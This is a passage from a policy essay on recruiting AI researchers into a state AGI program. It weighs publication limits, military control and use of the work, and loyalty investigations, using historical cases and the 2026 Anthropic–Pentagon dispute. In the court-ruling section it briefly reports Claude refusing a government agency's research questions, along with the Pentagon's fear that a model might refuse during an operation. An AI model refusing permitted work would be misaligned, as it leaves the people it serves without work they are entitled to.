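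The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a dialogue with the academics. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group, which recommended voluntary review in 1981. Authors would send their papers to the agency, which could ask for changes and explain why as far as secrecy allowed. The authors could refuse and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review threatened academic freedom.

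Many cryptographers took part, and the agency seems to have asked for few changes. Open research on encryption still flourished, but the record does not show whether the system kept anything important secret.

A state AGI program could offer a similar arrangement to university partners and staff whose work is unclassified, with quick answers and an outside panel to hear disputes. Most of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to share general methods but not necessarily models, and this arrangement would come close to allowing that. It would not work for the program's central secrets, because an author who could overrule the reviewers could publish them. Unlike the cryptographers, whose jobs and funding did not depend on the agency, the program's staff would be asking their own employer for permission.

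### What the labs already withhold

A publication ban deprives researchers of credit they could carry to their next job and of criticism from outsiders who might find mistakes. Biologists and PhD candidates put a substantial price on being able to publish, but frontier labs have been reducing that freedom, so recruits from those labs would have less of it to lose.

In 2023 Google decided to release AI papers only after it had used the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the vetting of papers had since become stricter. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds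 that the company now holds back "strategic" papers for six months. One researcher there could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

Some DeepMind staff left over the restrictions. One said that being unable to publish amounts to the end of a research career, according to El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*. The article also reports that the company blocked a paper suggesting that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4.

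Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* reports that later in 2025 Meta began requiring an extra review of papers from its fundamental research lab, which upset some of the staff. Yann LeCun considered stepping down, partly over another scientist's appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. heise online's *FAIR* reports that Meta denied having prevented anyone from publishing.

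The trend has continued in 2026. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found the most advanced models are now the least transparent. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted some control over what outside safety evaluators publish about their models, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026).

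If full freedom to publish is worth a quarter of a researcher's pay, as Stern's study of biologists suggests, and a lab now allows a fifth of that freedom, a state ban would cost the researcher roughly 5 percent of pay. On $2 million a year, that is $100,000, compared with $500,000 for a researcher who had full freedom to publish. This assumes that labs allow a fifth of full freedom and that its value falls in proportion.

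A publication ban would affect some researchers much more than others. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left DeepMind for Anthropic because getting papers approved had become much harder. Carlini (2025) writes in *Career Update* that Anthropic seemed to share his view that companies should publish safety research but need not publish how they train models. Under a state ban, someone who trains models at such a lab would lose little freedom to publish, while a safety researcher might lose nearly all of it. A program that wanted safety-minded researchers could promise to publish most of their work, though some of it would describe weaknesses in secret models.

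Carlini admits that he was able to be choosy and had received assurances that others might not get. People like him may already have left the labs with the tightest rules, so the staff who remain there would probably be easier for a program to recruit.

Company secrecy is also much easier to escape. A six-month embargo expires on its own, whereas the government may keep information classified for 25 years or longer. Carlini chose Anthropic over starting a non-profit partly because he could leave after two months if the job turned out badly. A recruit to a secret program would wait about eight months to get in and could not take the work to their next employer.

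## Military command and military use of the work

Researchers who could accept secrecy may still object to military involvement, either because they don't want to take orders from soldiers or because they don't want their work used for killing or surveillance. Putting civilians in charge can meet the first objection but not the second.

### The uniforms at Los Alamos

General Groves wanted Los Alamos to be an Army laboratory whose scientists were commissioned officers. Oppenheimer agreed at first, and even ordered himself a lieutenant colonel's uniform. But most of the scientists doing defense research worked for universities under government contract and were reluctant to put on uniforms, Seidel writes in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*.

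At the Biltmore Hotel in New York on 30 January 1943, Oppenheimer met several of the physicists he needed, including Isidor Rabi, deputy director of the MIT laboratory developing radar, and Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist who worked there. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory. He recalled that it took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer, and that the group was "horrified" to learn that scientists would join the Army.

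Rabi and the others told Oppenheimer that the laboratory had to be civilian if the project was to succeed. They expected friction and poor morale under military control, but they worried more that a superior officer would settle a scientific dispute wrongly and the whole laboratory would have to follow the order. An officer also can't resign at will, and disobeying a lawful order is a crime under military law. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had worked with Army officers on radar, and both thought military control too inflexible for this work.

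These men were already helping to fight a war, so most of them objected to military command of the work. Rabi also objected to its military use, and told Oppenheimer that he did not want a bomb to be the culmination of three centuries of physics. That may be part of the reason he stayed with radar and only advised Los Alamos, even after Groves gave way on command.

Groves and James Conant, the government's senior science administrator, set out a compromise in a letter that Oppenheimer could show to recruits. Under *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943), the laboratory would start on "a strictly civilian basis" through a contract with the University of California. Its staff would become commissioned officers when the dangerous large-scale experiments began, no earlier than 1944, but nobody hired as a civilian would have to accept a commission. Oppenheimer would be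 responsible for the science and the civilians' secrecy, while the Army's commanding officer on the site would be responsible for the soldiers, guards and housing.

When Bacher took the job, he also handed in a resignation that would take effect "on the day it became a military project", as he explained in an interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The laboratory never became a military project. As far as Bacher knew, Groves never mentioned the subject again, and Bacher thought Groves had come to agree with the scientists. By 1944 the Army also had less reason to insist on making it one, because the laboratory had grown very large and civilians were handling dangerous work without the trouble the Army had expected.

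The episode is good evidence that military command can deter the best recruits. Oppenheimer told Conant that without civilian status he would lose the MIT physicists, and that many who had already agreed to come would reconsider. He had reason to exaggerate the danger, but Bacher's resignation letter suggests it was real. Even with the concession, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer set out to recruit came, and some of the others stayed away because their employers would not release them. Oppenheimer's deputy, Edward Condon, resigned soon after arriving because he disagreed with Groves over compartmentalization.

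None of the main proposals for a state AGI program would put researchers in uniform, and some people in AI are willing to wear one. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, and its former research chief, Bob McGrew. They kept their civilian careers, so accepting carried little risk. In a state AGI program, military command would more likely mean a defense official setting the schedule, choosing which capabilities to build and deciding whether to stop a training run. Physicists in 1943 objected to that kind of authority as much as to uniforms.

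The 1943 settlement would be easy for a state AGI program to copy, since the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories still follow roughly the same pattern. But it gave the scientists control over their experiments and not over the bomb, so those who tried to influence its use in 1945 could only write reports and petitions.

### From Maven to the Anthropic dispute

The 2018 protest over Project Maven was about military use of the work, since Google's engineers worked for a civilian company and nobody proposed putting them under military command. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* recounts that Google let the contract expire and published AI Principles promising not to develop technology designed to cause harm or surveillance that violated international norms.

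The protest changed Google for a while but did not stop the military project. Google dropped its specific pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, and the data company Palantir's Maven software now helps military staff identify possible targets. This history would discourage an engineer who wants to prevent a military use of AI, not just avoid taking part in it.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain the paperwork, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". So Anthropic was already a military supplier when it fell out with the Pentagon.

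The dispute began when Anthropic renegotiated its contract early in 2026. It wanted safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military needed to be able to use commercial AI in all "lawful" operations. Talks broke down, and on 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's models in Pentagon work. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same pressure.

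OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the rush had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and negotiated additions to the agreement, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The day after he announced the changes, Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, resigned to join Anthropic. A few days later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned over the contract.

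Kalinowski wrote that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal autonomy without human authorization, "deserved more deliberation than they got". NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* adds that she complained mostly about the process and still had deep respect for Altman. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

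In April about 600 Google employees asked the company's leaders to stay out of classified military work, but Google signed a classified contract that month. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he argued against the deal internally for months. He drafted contract terms in his own time, had experts in military and surveillance law review them, and lobbied Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Google never evaluated Turner's proposal. Senior managers had insisted that the company would not sign.

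Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in the week of 21 October.

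### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued over both designations, and the two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a law on the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, and issued a permanent injunction. The judge also found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

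On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The statute behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

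The evidence included a refusal by Anthropic's model, Claude, to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

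In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

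If the ruling stands, a company working under state orders could not count on its terms of use to protect its staff from work they object to. The government might treat the terms themselves as a security risk.

### Who left and who stayed

Many more people protested in 2026 than resigned.

| What lab employees did | People |
|---|---|
| Signed "We Will Not Be Divided" (Google and OpenAI) | nearly 1,000 |
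| Signed the April petition (Google) | about 600 |
| Signed a court brief supporting Anthropic (OpenAI and Google DeepMind) | 37 |
| Resigned and publicly blamed a military contract | 4 |

Kalinowski, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori are the four who gave military work as a reason for leaving. It is doubtful that Schwarzer was a fifth, because his public message praised Anthropic's people and values and said that he wanted to return to research, without mentioning the Pentagon. The BBC reported that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Even if ten others left quietly for each of the four, the total would be only 44, from companies that employ thousands.

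Military work would deter very few researchers if the program took over the companies where they already work. That conclusion is much weaker for a program that has to recruit them, because declining an offer is easier than quitting a job.

If the researcher with $5 million in the bank and $15 million in unvested shares moved to a rival lab at the same $2 million a year, and the rival did not replace the lost shares, this person would have $11 million after three years instead of $26 million. With logarithmic utility, that is a loss of 0.86, so the researcher would resign only if the military contract lowered the value of the job by more than that. If the contract lowers it by 0.5, the researcher signs the petition and stays. A government lab doing the same military work would have to make up for the full 0.5, so its other attractions would need to be worth 2.01 instead of 1.51.

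But this assumes that the researcher's present lab does no military work. If it does, and the researcher already accepts a penalty of 0.2, only the difference of 0.3 counts against the state program. The May agreements may therefore have made it easier for a future program to recruit, because they left fewer labs where researchers can avoid Pentagon work. A state program would still probably put researchers closer to military work than Google does, where someone can work on routing electricity for years before a defense contract arrives.

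Resignation counts also leave out people who object in silence. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google said it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. The resignations may also overstate the deterrent, because those who left had other grievances. Liguori objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel and to the race to build AI agents, and Turner objected to Google's part in immigration enforcement.

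### Whether Anthropic gained recruits

The Wall Street Journal called Anthropic's benefit in the competition for talent "momentary", and it gives little evidence of that benefit. Schwarzer is the only recruit it names. Kalinowski wrote that she was taking some time off and would stay in robotics.

When Meta offered researchers packages worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars in the summer of 2025, Anthropic refused to raise pay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic lost two people to Meta while OpenAI lost several dozen. He has an interest in presenting his company this way, and Meta's campaign came months before the Pentagon dispute, so the dispute can't explain why staff stayed then. Still, the figures suggest that a lab's values can keep people from leaving for very large offers, which makes Anthropic's staff hard for a state program to recruit.

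Anthropic also earned its goodwill without refusing military work. It had signed a Pentagon contract and wanted to keep it, with two uses excluded. A state program that accepted similar limits might attract some of the same people, but one that insisted on every lawful use would be asking them to accept terms their employer had gone to court to avoid.

### The case for letting the government decide

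Many people think the protesters are wrong about who should set the limits. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a war and courts can review what the military does, but nobody elected the head of an AI company or its engineers. If a company's terms of use determine which operations go ahead, a private firm has a veto over national defense and can change those terms whenever it likes. The Pentagon's fear that a model will refuse in the middle of an operation is a practical version of the same argument.

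Supporters of this view can add that most AI staff seem willing to do defense work. In CSET's survey, fewer than a quarter felt negative about Pentagon projects. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, found that AI firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that its contract rules and buying practices were among the main obstacles to working with it. But he surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers, whose engineers may be less willing to do the work.

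One reply is that "lawful" can include uses nobody has yet considered, because lawmakers wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read and connect millions of people's records. That supports Kalinowski's complaint that the decisions needed more deliberation. It equally supports action by Congress, which would leave the decision with elected officials.

The argument about democracy also helps recruitment less than it seems to, because it concerns who should decide for the country. A researcher can fully accept its answer and still decline to build the weapon. In a state program, the state would be both employer and customer, and a volunteer who disliked its decisions could only stay away or leave.

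Still, the argument could attract researchers who distrust company executives more than generals, since they might prefer an institution that answers to Congress. Turner thinks Google could work with Western democracies and compete with China without giving in to every demand from the president, so even some of those who resigned would consider government work on the right terms.

### What researchers asked for, and what a state could grant

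The open letter and Anthropic sought limits on use, while the April petition asked Google to avoid classified military work altogether. Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts both mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Kirsch objected that Google seems to have no right to veto a use and little ability to see how the Pentagon deploys its models.

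| Request | Could a state program grant it? |
|---|---|
| Civilians direct the research | Yes, as at Los Alamos |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Yes, if Congress writes it into law |
| A person authorizes lethal force | Yes in principle, though officials would judge what counts as authorization |
| Staff can see how the military uses the models | Partly, for cleared staff or an outside board |
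| Staff or the lab can veto a use | Almost certainly not |
| No military work | Only in a civilian program like Apollo |

A state program could let its staff see more of how the military uses their work than a company could. Google's engineers cannot see how a model is used on a classified network, but a state program's staff would have clearances, and a few of them could inspect the military uses and report to a board. Compartmentalization would limit what the rest could see, because most researchers would have no official need to know.

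Limits on military use would be harder to enforce in a state program than in a company. Anthropic could refuse a contract term, sue when the Pentagon punished it and win at least one of its cases. A government laboratory lacks that independence because a promise from one part of the executive branch to another lasts only as long as the president wants it to. A contractor-run lab could write limits into its contract, but the government can change contractors, as it did in 2006 when it ended the University of California's sole management of Los Alamos. Researchers could rely only on limits set by Congress, and only if someone outside the program had the right to sue over violations.

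It would be easier to exempt individuals. The program could promise that nobody has to work on weapons or surveillance, much as Groves and Conant promised that no civilian had to accept a commission. This would satisfy people who only want to avoid doing military work themselves, but not Liguori, who worked on electricity grids and resigned because of what her employer did with AI elsewhere. The exemption would be even less effective in an AGI program, because researchers who improved the central model would also improve its military uses.

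Bacher's approach might suit such people better. A recruit could submit a resignation in advance that takes effect if the program does something the letter rules out, such as using its models to select targets without human approval. The recruit would need some way of learning that this had happened, and the program's leaders would need to believe that enough people had signed similar letters for their departure to damage the program.

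## Loyalty investigations and political interference

Governments have investigated scientists because of their friends, their advice and their ancestry, and have removed technical officials for political reasons. A resignation letter written in advance helps a researcher leave a program that breaks its promises, but it gives no protection against being investigated or removed. This risk is much lower at a frontier lab, so it counts against a state job even for researchers who like the mission.

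### How a few cases deter many people

Candidates can roughly predict the result of an ordinary clearance check because they know their own debts and foreign contacts. A loyalty investigation is harder to predict because a new government may judge the same facts differently. It can be based on something that was lawful and unremarkable when the researcher did it, so researchers can't prepare for one by behaving well from now on.

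The joining condition gives an idea of how much a small risk matters. The young researcher in the invented example had $0.5 million saved, expected to earn another $20 million after leaving the program, and needed a V of 0.22 to join. Suppose there is also a probability r that an accusation ends this person's career, so that the $20 million never comes. The condition becomes

V > 0.22 + 2.83 × r

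The 2.83 is ln(21.25/1.25), the utility lost by ending up with $1.25 million instead of $21.25 million. The required V is 0.28 if r is 2 percent and 0.50 if r is 10 percent.

Candidates have to guess r from very few cases. Someone who knows of 50 comparable appointments, one of which ended in a political removal, might put r at 2 percent. If the next appointment also ended that way, the estimate would rise to 2 in 51, or 3.9 percent, and the required V to 0.33. For someone who knows of 100 removals in 5,000 appointments, one more would barely change the estimate. A single public case therefore does the most damage to a new program. Secrecy adds to the damage because outsiders hear about scandals but not uneventful careers.

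The formula assumes that an accusation ruins a person's job prospects everywhere. If the labs would readily rehire someone the government had dismissed, most of the penalty disappears.

### Truman's loyalty program

In March 1947 President Truman ordered a loyalty check on every civilian federal employee. Boards could dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to think disloyal, and could count "sympathetic association" with a suspect group as evidence. In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal to reasonable doubt about an employee's loyalty. Accused employees often could not find out who had informed on them.

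More than five million federal workers went through the screening between 1947 and 1956, according to LPE Project's *The Economic Style as Red Scare Legacy*. About 2,700 lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned, together about one in 340 of those screened. These figures understate the risk, because thousands more kept their jobs only after hearings and appeals, sometimes after months without pay, and being cleared was often only a reprieve. Boards looked for "subversive tendencies", which could include sympathy for the underdog or a wife keeping her own surname. The FBI also checked old voter registrations without telling the accused.

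Physics Today's *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* describes how investigators searched for subversive intent in the politics of scientists who argued for arms control, international scientific cooperation or civil rights. Condon, who had quit Los Alamos over compartmentalization, went on to direct the National Bureau of Standards. In 1948 a congressional committee called him one of the weakest links in atomic security. World History Commons' *Science, Technology, and US Military Industrial Complex during Cold War* recounts that he thought atomic bombs were too dangerous for any one country to control, a mainstream opinion at the time, and that scientific bodies protested on his behalf.

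Loyalty boards repeatedly cleared Condon. He left for a glass company in 1951, but his work there also required a clearance. In 1954 the Navy secretary suspended his newly granted clearance, and Condon gave up that job as well.

Loyalty investigations also affected people who handled no secrets. Edsall, in *Kicking Joe McCarthy Out of the Lab*, recalls rumors at an April 1954 meeting of biomedical scientists that respected colleagues had run into trouble over government grants for unclassified research. Universities were little help. Schrecker, in *Protecting the Myth of the Ivory Tower*, writes that only a few of the professors who lost their jobs could find new ones. The rest went without academic work for nearly ten years, and either left the country or gave up scholarship.

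The 1950s are probably a poor guide to the present here. An AI researcher whom the government dismissed in 2026 would have several rich companies to go to, at least one of which has fought the government in court. The relevant r, the chance of losing a whole career, is probably much lower than it was for a 1950s physicist with left-wing friends.

*McCarthyism, Media, and Political Repression* (Tan and Wang, 2024) finds that accused actors and screenwriters in Hollywood suffered career setbacks, and that filmmakers who had escaped accusation began avoiding progressive subjects. The accusations tended to hit people with dissenting views, so others could see which opinions were dangerous. Film studios depended on public approval in a way that laboratories don't, so the effect may not be the same size among researchers. Academics' fear had a basis too, since the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and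 Wagner Thielens counted 990 incidents that threatened teachers' careers, according to *A New Study Shows What Happened To Social Scientists*.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

In November 1953 a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Robert Oppenheimer was more probably than not a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the Atomic Energy Commission sent him a list of charges. Most of the charges were about people he had known. His wife, his brother and a former fiancée had belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given security officers false accounts of a 1943 conversation in which a friend, Haakon Chevalier, raised the idea of passing information to the Soviets. The commission also charged him with opposing the building of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and continuing to resist it after Truman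 approved it.

Officials had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations with Communists since 1943, when General Groves overruled his security staff and had him cleared. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed the file again in 1947 and left the clearance in place.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer could use secret documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because the majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On 29 June the commission upheld the result by four votes to one, relying on his character and associations rather than his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. His clearance would have expired the next day anyway. Isidor Rabi had told the board that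 Oppenheimer was only a consultant, and that the government could have stopped consulting him if it didn't want his advice.

The Oppenheimer case suggested to other scientists that officials could revoke a clearance over facts they had already excused, and that giving advice was risky. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, warned the board that the charges could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions. Hundreds of staff at Los Alamos signed a protest. Many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better. The weapons laboratories kept working, though, and nobody seems to have measured how many scientists stayed away because of the case.

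In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the 1954 decision on the grounds that the commission had broken its own rules.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at Caltech and advised the American military on rockets. In 1949 he applied for citizenship. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his clearance because investigators believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. Unable to continue his research, he decided to return to China, but officials detained him and kept him in the country for five years, hoping his knowledge would go out of date.

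The United States let Qian Xuesen leave in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners. He went on to lead China's missile program. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted him to stay, later called the affair the stupidest thing the country had ever done.

China had Soviet help with missiles in the late 1950s, so it would probably have built them without Qian, though more slowly. Officials who reviewed him in 1950, just as the Korean War began, had some reason to be cautious about a man with family in China. But whether or not he had ever been a Communist, the Army lost his work and a rival gained it. A program that wrongly excludes a leading AI researcher could also lose that person's work to a rival, particularly if the researcher has a good offer from abroad.

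### The China Initiative

In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, but it often targeted university scientists of Chinese origin for failing to disclose ties with Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists openly investigated and two dozen charged with crimes. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later.

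The department ended the program in February 2022 but expanded its overall effort against hostile states, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. *The China Initiative must end*, an opinion article from the same week, objected that 2,000 cases were still open. It also noted that MIT had supported Chen, while most universities had not supported their staff in such cases.

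Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin working at American universities about their feelings and plans.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
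| Wished to avoid applying for federal grants (grant holders only) | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

Engineers and computer scientists were much more likely than other respondents to want to avoid applying for federal grants, the closest thing in the survey to taking a state job. The difference disappeared once Xie and colleagues accounted for how afraid respondents were. Among the 445 people who wanted to avoid grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 percent thought their Chinese collaborations would make them suspects. Applying for a security clearance involves a much longer form, and lying on it is a crime.

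The survey has serious limits, some of which Xie and colleagues point out. They had no list of all such scientists to sample from, and an Asian American scholars' group sponsored the survey, so frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues expect this bias and respondents' wish to give acceptable answers to exaggerate the Initiative's effect. The survey took place during the pandemic, and 83 percent of respondents had been insulted outside work in the past year. Government investigations made 67 percent of them feel unsafe, and anti-Asian hate and violence 65 percent. Without a survey from before 2018 for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the fear was new.

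People who think about leaving usually don't leave. Xie and colleagues say the number who have returned to China is very small relative to the Chinese-American scientific workforce, and most of the Chinese-trained AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced were still at American institutions in 2025. Returns had been rising for years before the China Initiative. Among junior scholars, they reached four to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018 and, outside the life sciences, five to six times that level by 2021. This pattern fits the Initiative adding a push to an already strong pull from China.

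Scientists' later publications provide better evidence. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began its own investigations of grant holders' foreign ties in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* finds that researchers who had previously worked with partners in China published fewer life-science papers afterwards, and that their papers had less influence. The study also interviewed 12 scientists, about half of them of Chinese heritage. Most said their research had suffered, and nearly all were reluctant to begin or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. The agency's director later acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues, which she called unintended.

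Song-Chun Zhu may be a more recent case like Qian's. Zhu, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and a widely shared Chinese article thanked President Trump for sending him home. He now directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The article is weak evidence of his reasons because its author used a pseudonym and China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige.

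A change of president would probably not remove this deterrent. *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy* (2026) cautions against blaming only the Trump administrations, because many other rules create barriers for professors who work with Chinese nationals. A program with the stated purpose of beating China would have to persuade these researchers that it trusted them. Most of those surveyed said they wanted to help.

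### Three directors at the testing center

Condon's old bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the center that tests AI models for the American government. Early in 2025, NIST dismissed dozens of probationary employees during government-wide staff cuts. New hires are the easiest to dismiss because they have few rights of appeal, and an agency that has just started recruiting AI specialists has many new hires.

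That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the center's name. He said officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that the center would now evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. He lost the job after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed when it realized he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The department thanked Burns, said it had decided to go in a different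 direction, and praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

AI researchers would find Burns's removal the most alarming case, because he had the background a state AGI program would need. If working for a particular lab can disqualify someone after they have accepted the job, candidates who leave Anthropic give up their unvested shares for a post they might hold for less than a week. The decision could be defended on the grounds that the center tests Anthropic's models and the government was in a legal dispute with the company. But officials did not give that reason, and they could have raised it before appointing him.

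Fall resigned in July after three months. His departure is weaker evidence of interference because an official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason for the resignation, and that the center was missing from the list of participants in a new government program for reporting security flaws. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The department told Axios that it expected to name a successor in the coming weeks (*Scoop*, 2026), but the post had no permanent holder in November.

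By then the center had also stopped publishing its test results. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees might soften findings to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president would bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The two former officials who described the arrangement withheld their names because they feared repercussions for staff still there.

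### Political questions and a change of vocabulary

In May 2025 the administration told agencies to ask applicants for most federal jobs four short essay questions, including one on how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. The stated aim was to hire capable and patriotic people on merit. The Office of Personnel Management has told agencies not to treat the answers as an ideological test, but applicants cannot see how a hiring manager reads them. Unions sued over the policy-priorities question that November. In January 2025 the president also revived a plan to make it easier to fire people in about 50,000 career posts that influence policy. He defended the plan as a way to hold officials accountable.

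Security clearances have become part of these disputes. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and said the 2020 election was secure. In the order, Trump accused him of using his office to censor speech. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, and Krebs resigned within days. Researchers might worry that they could lose their own access because of a colleague's past.

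The order replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" is a much smaller burden on researchers. The White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. Agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites and reports, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old one wherever the order applies, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. According to the order, the technology now does much more than imitate people. Trump said that it isn't artificial and is very powerful, MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. Hindustan Times reports that the change is meant to improve public opinion of the technology, whose expansion has caused a backlash.

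Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than people. The order applies the name to everything the law defines as artificial intelligence, including very simple systems. A safety researcher at a federal agency would therefore struggle to write, in an official report, that super intelligence does not exist yet and might be dangerous when it does. Few people would refuse a job over this alone, but it might put off candidates who wonder whether the same officials would let them report an unwelcome test result.

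### The case for vetting and political control

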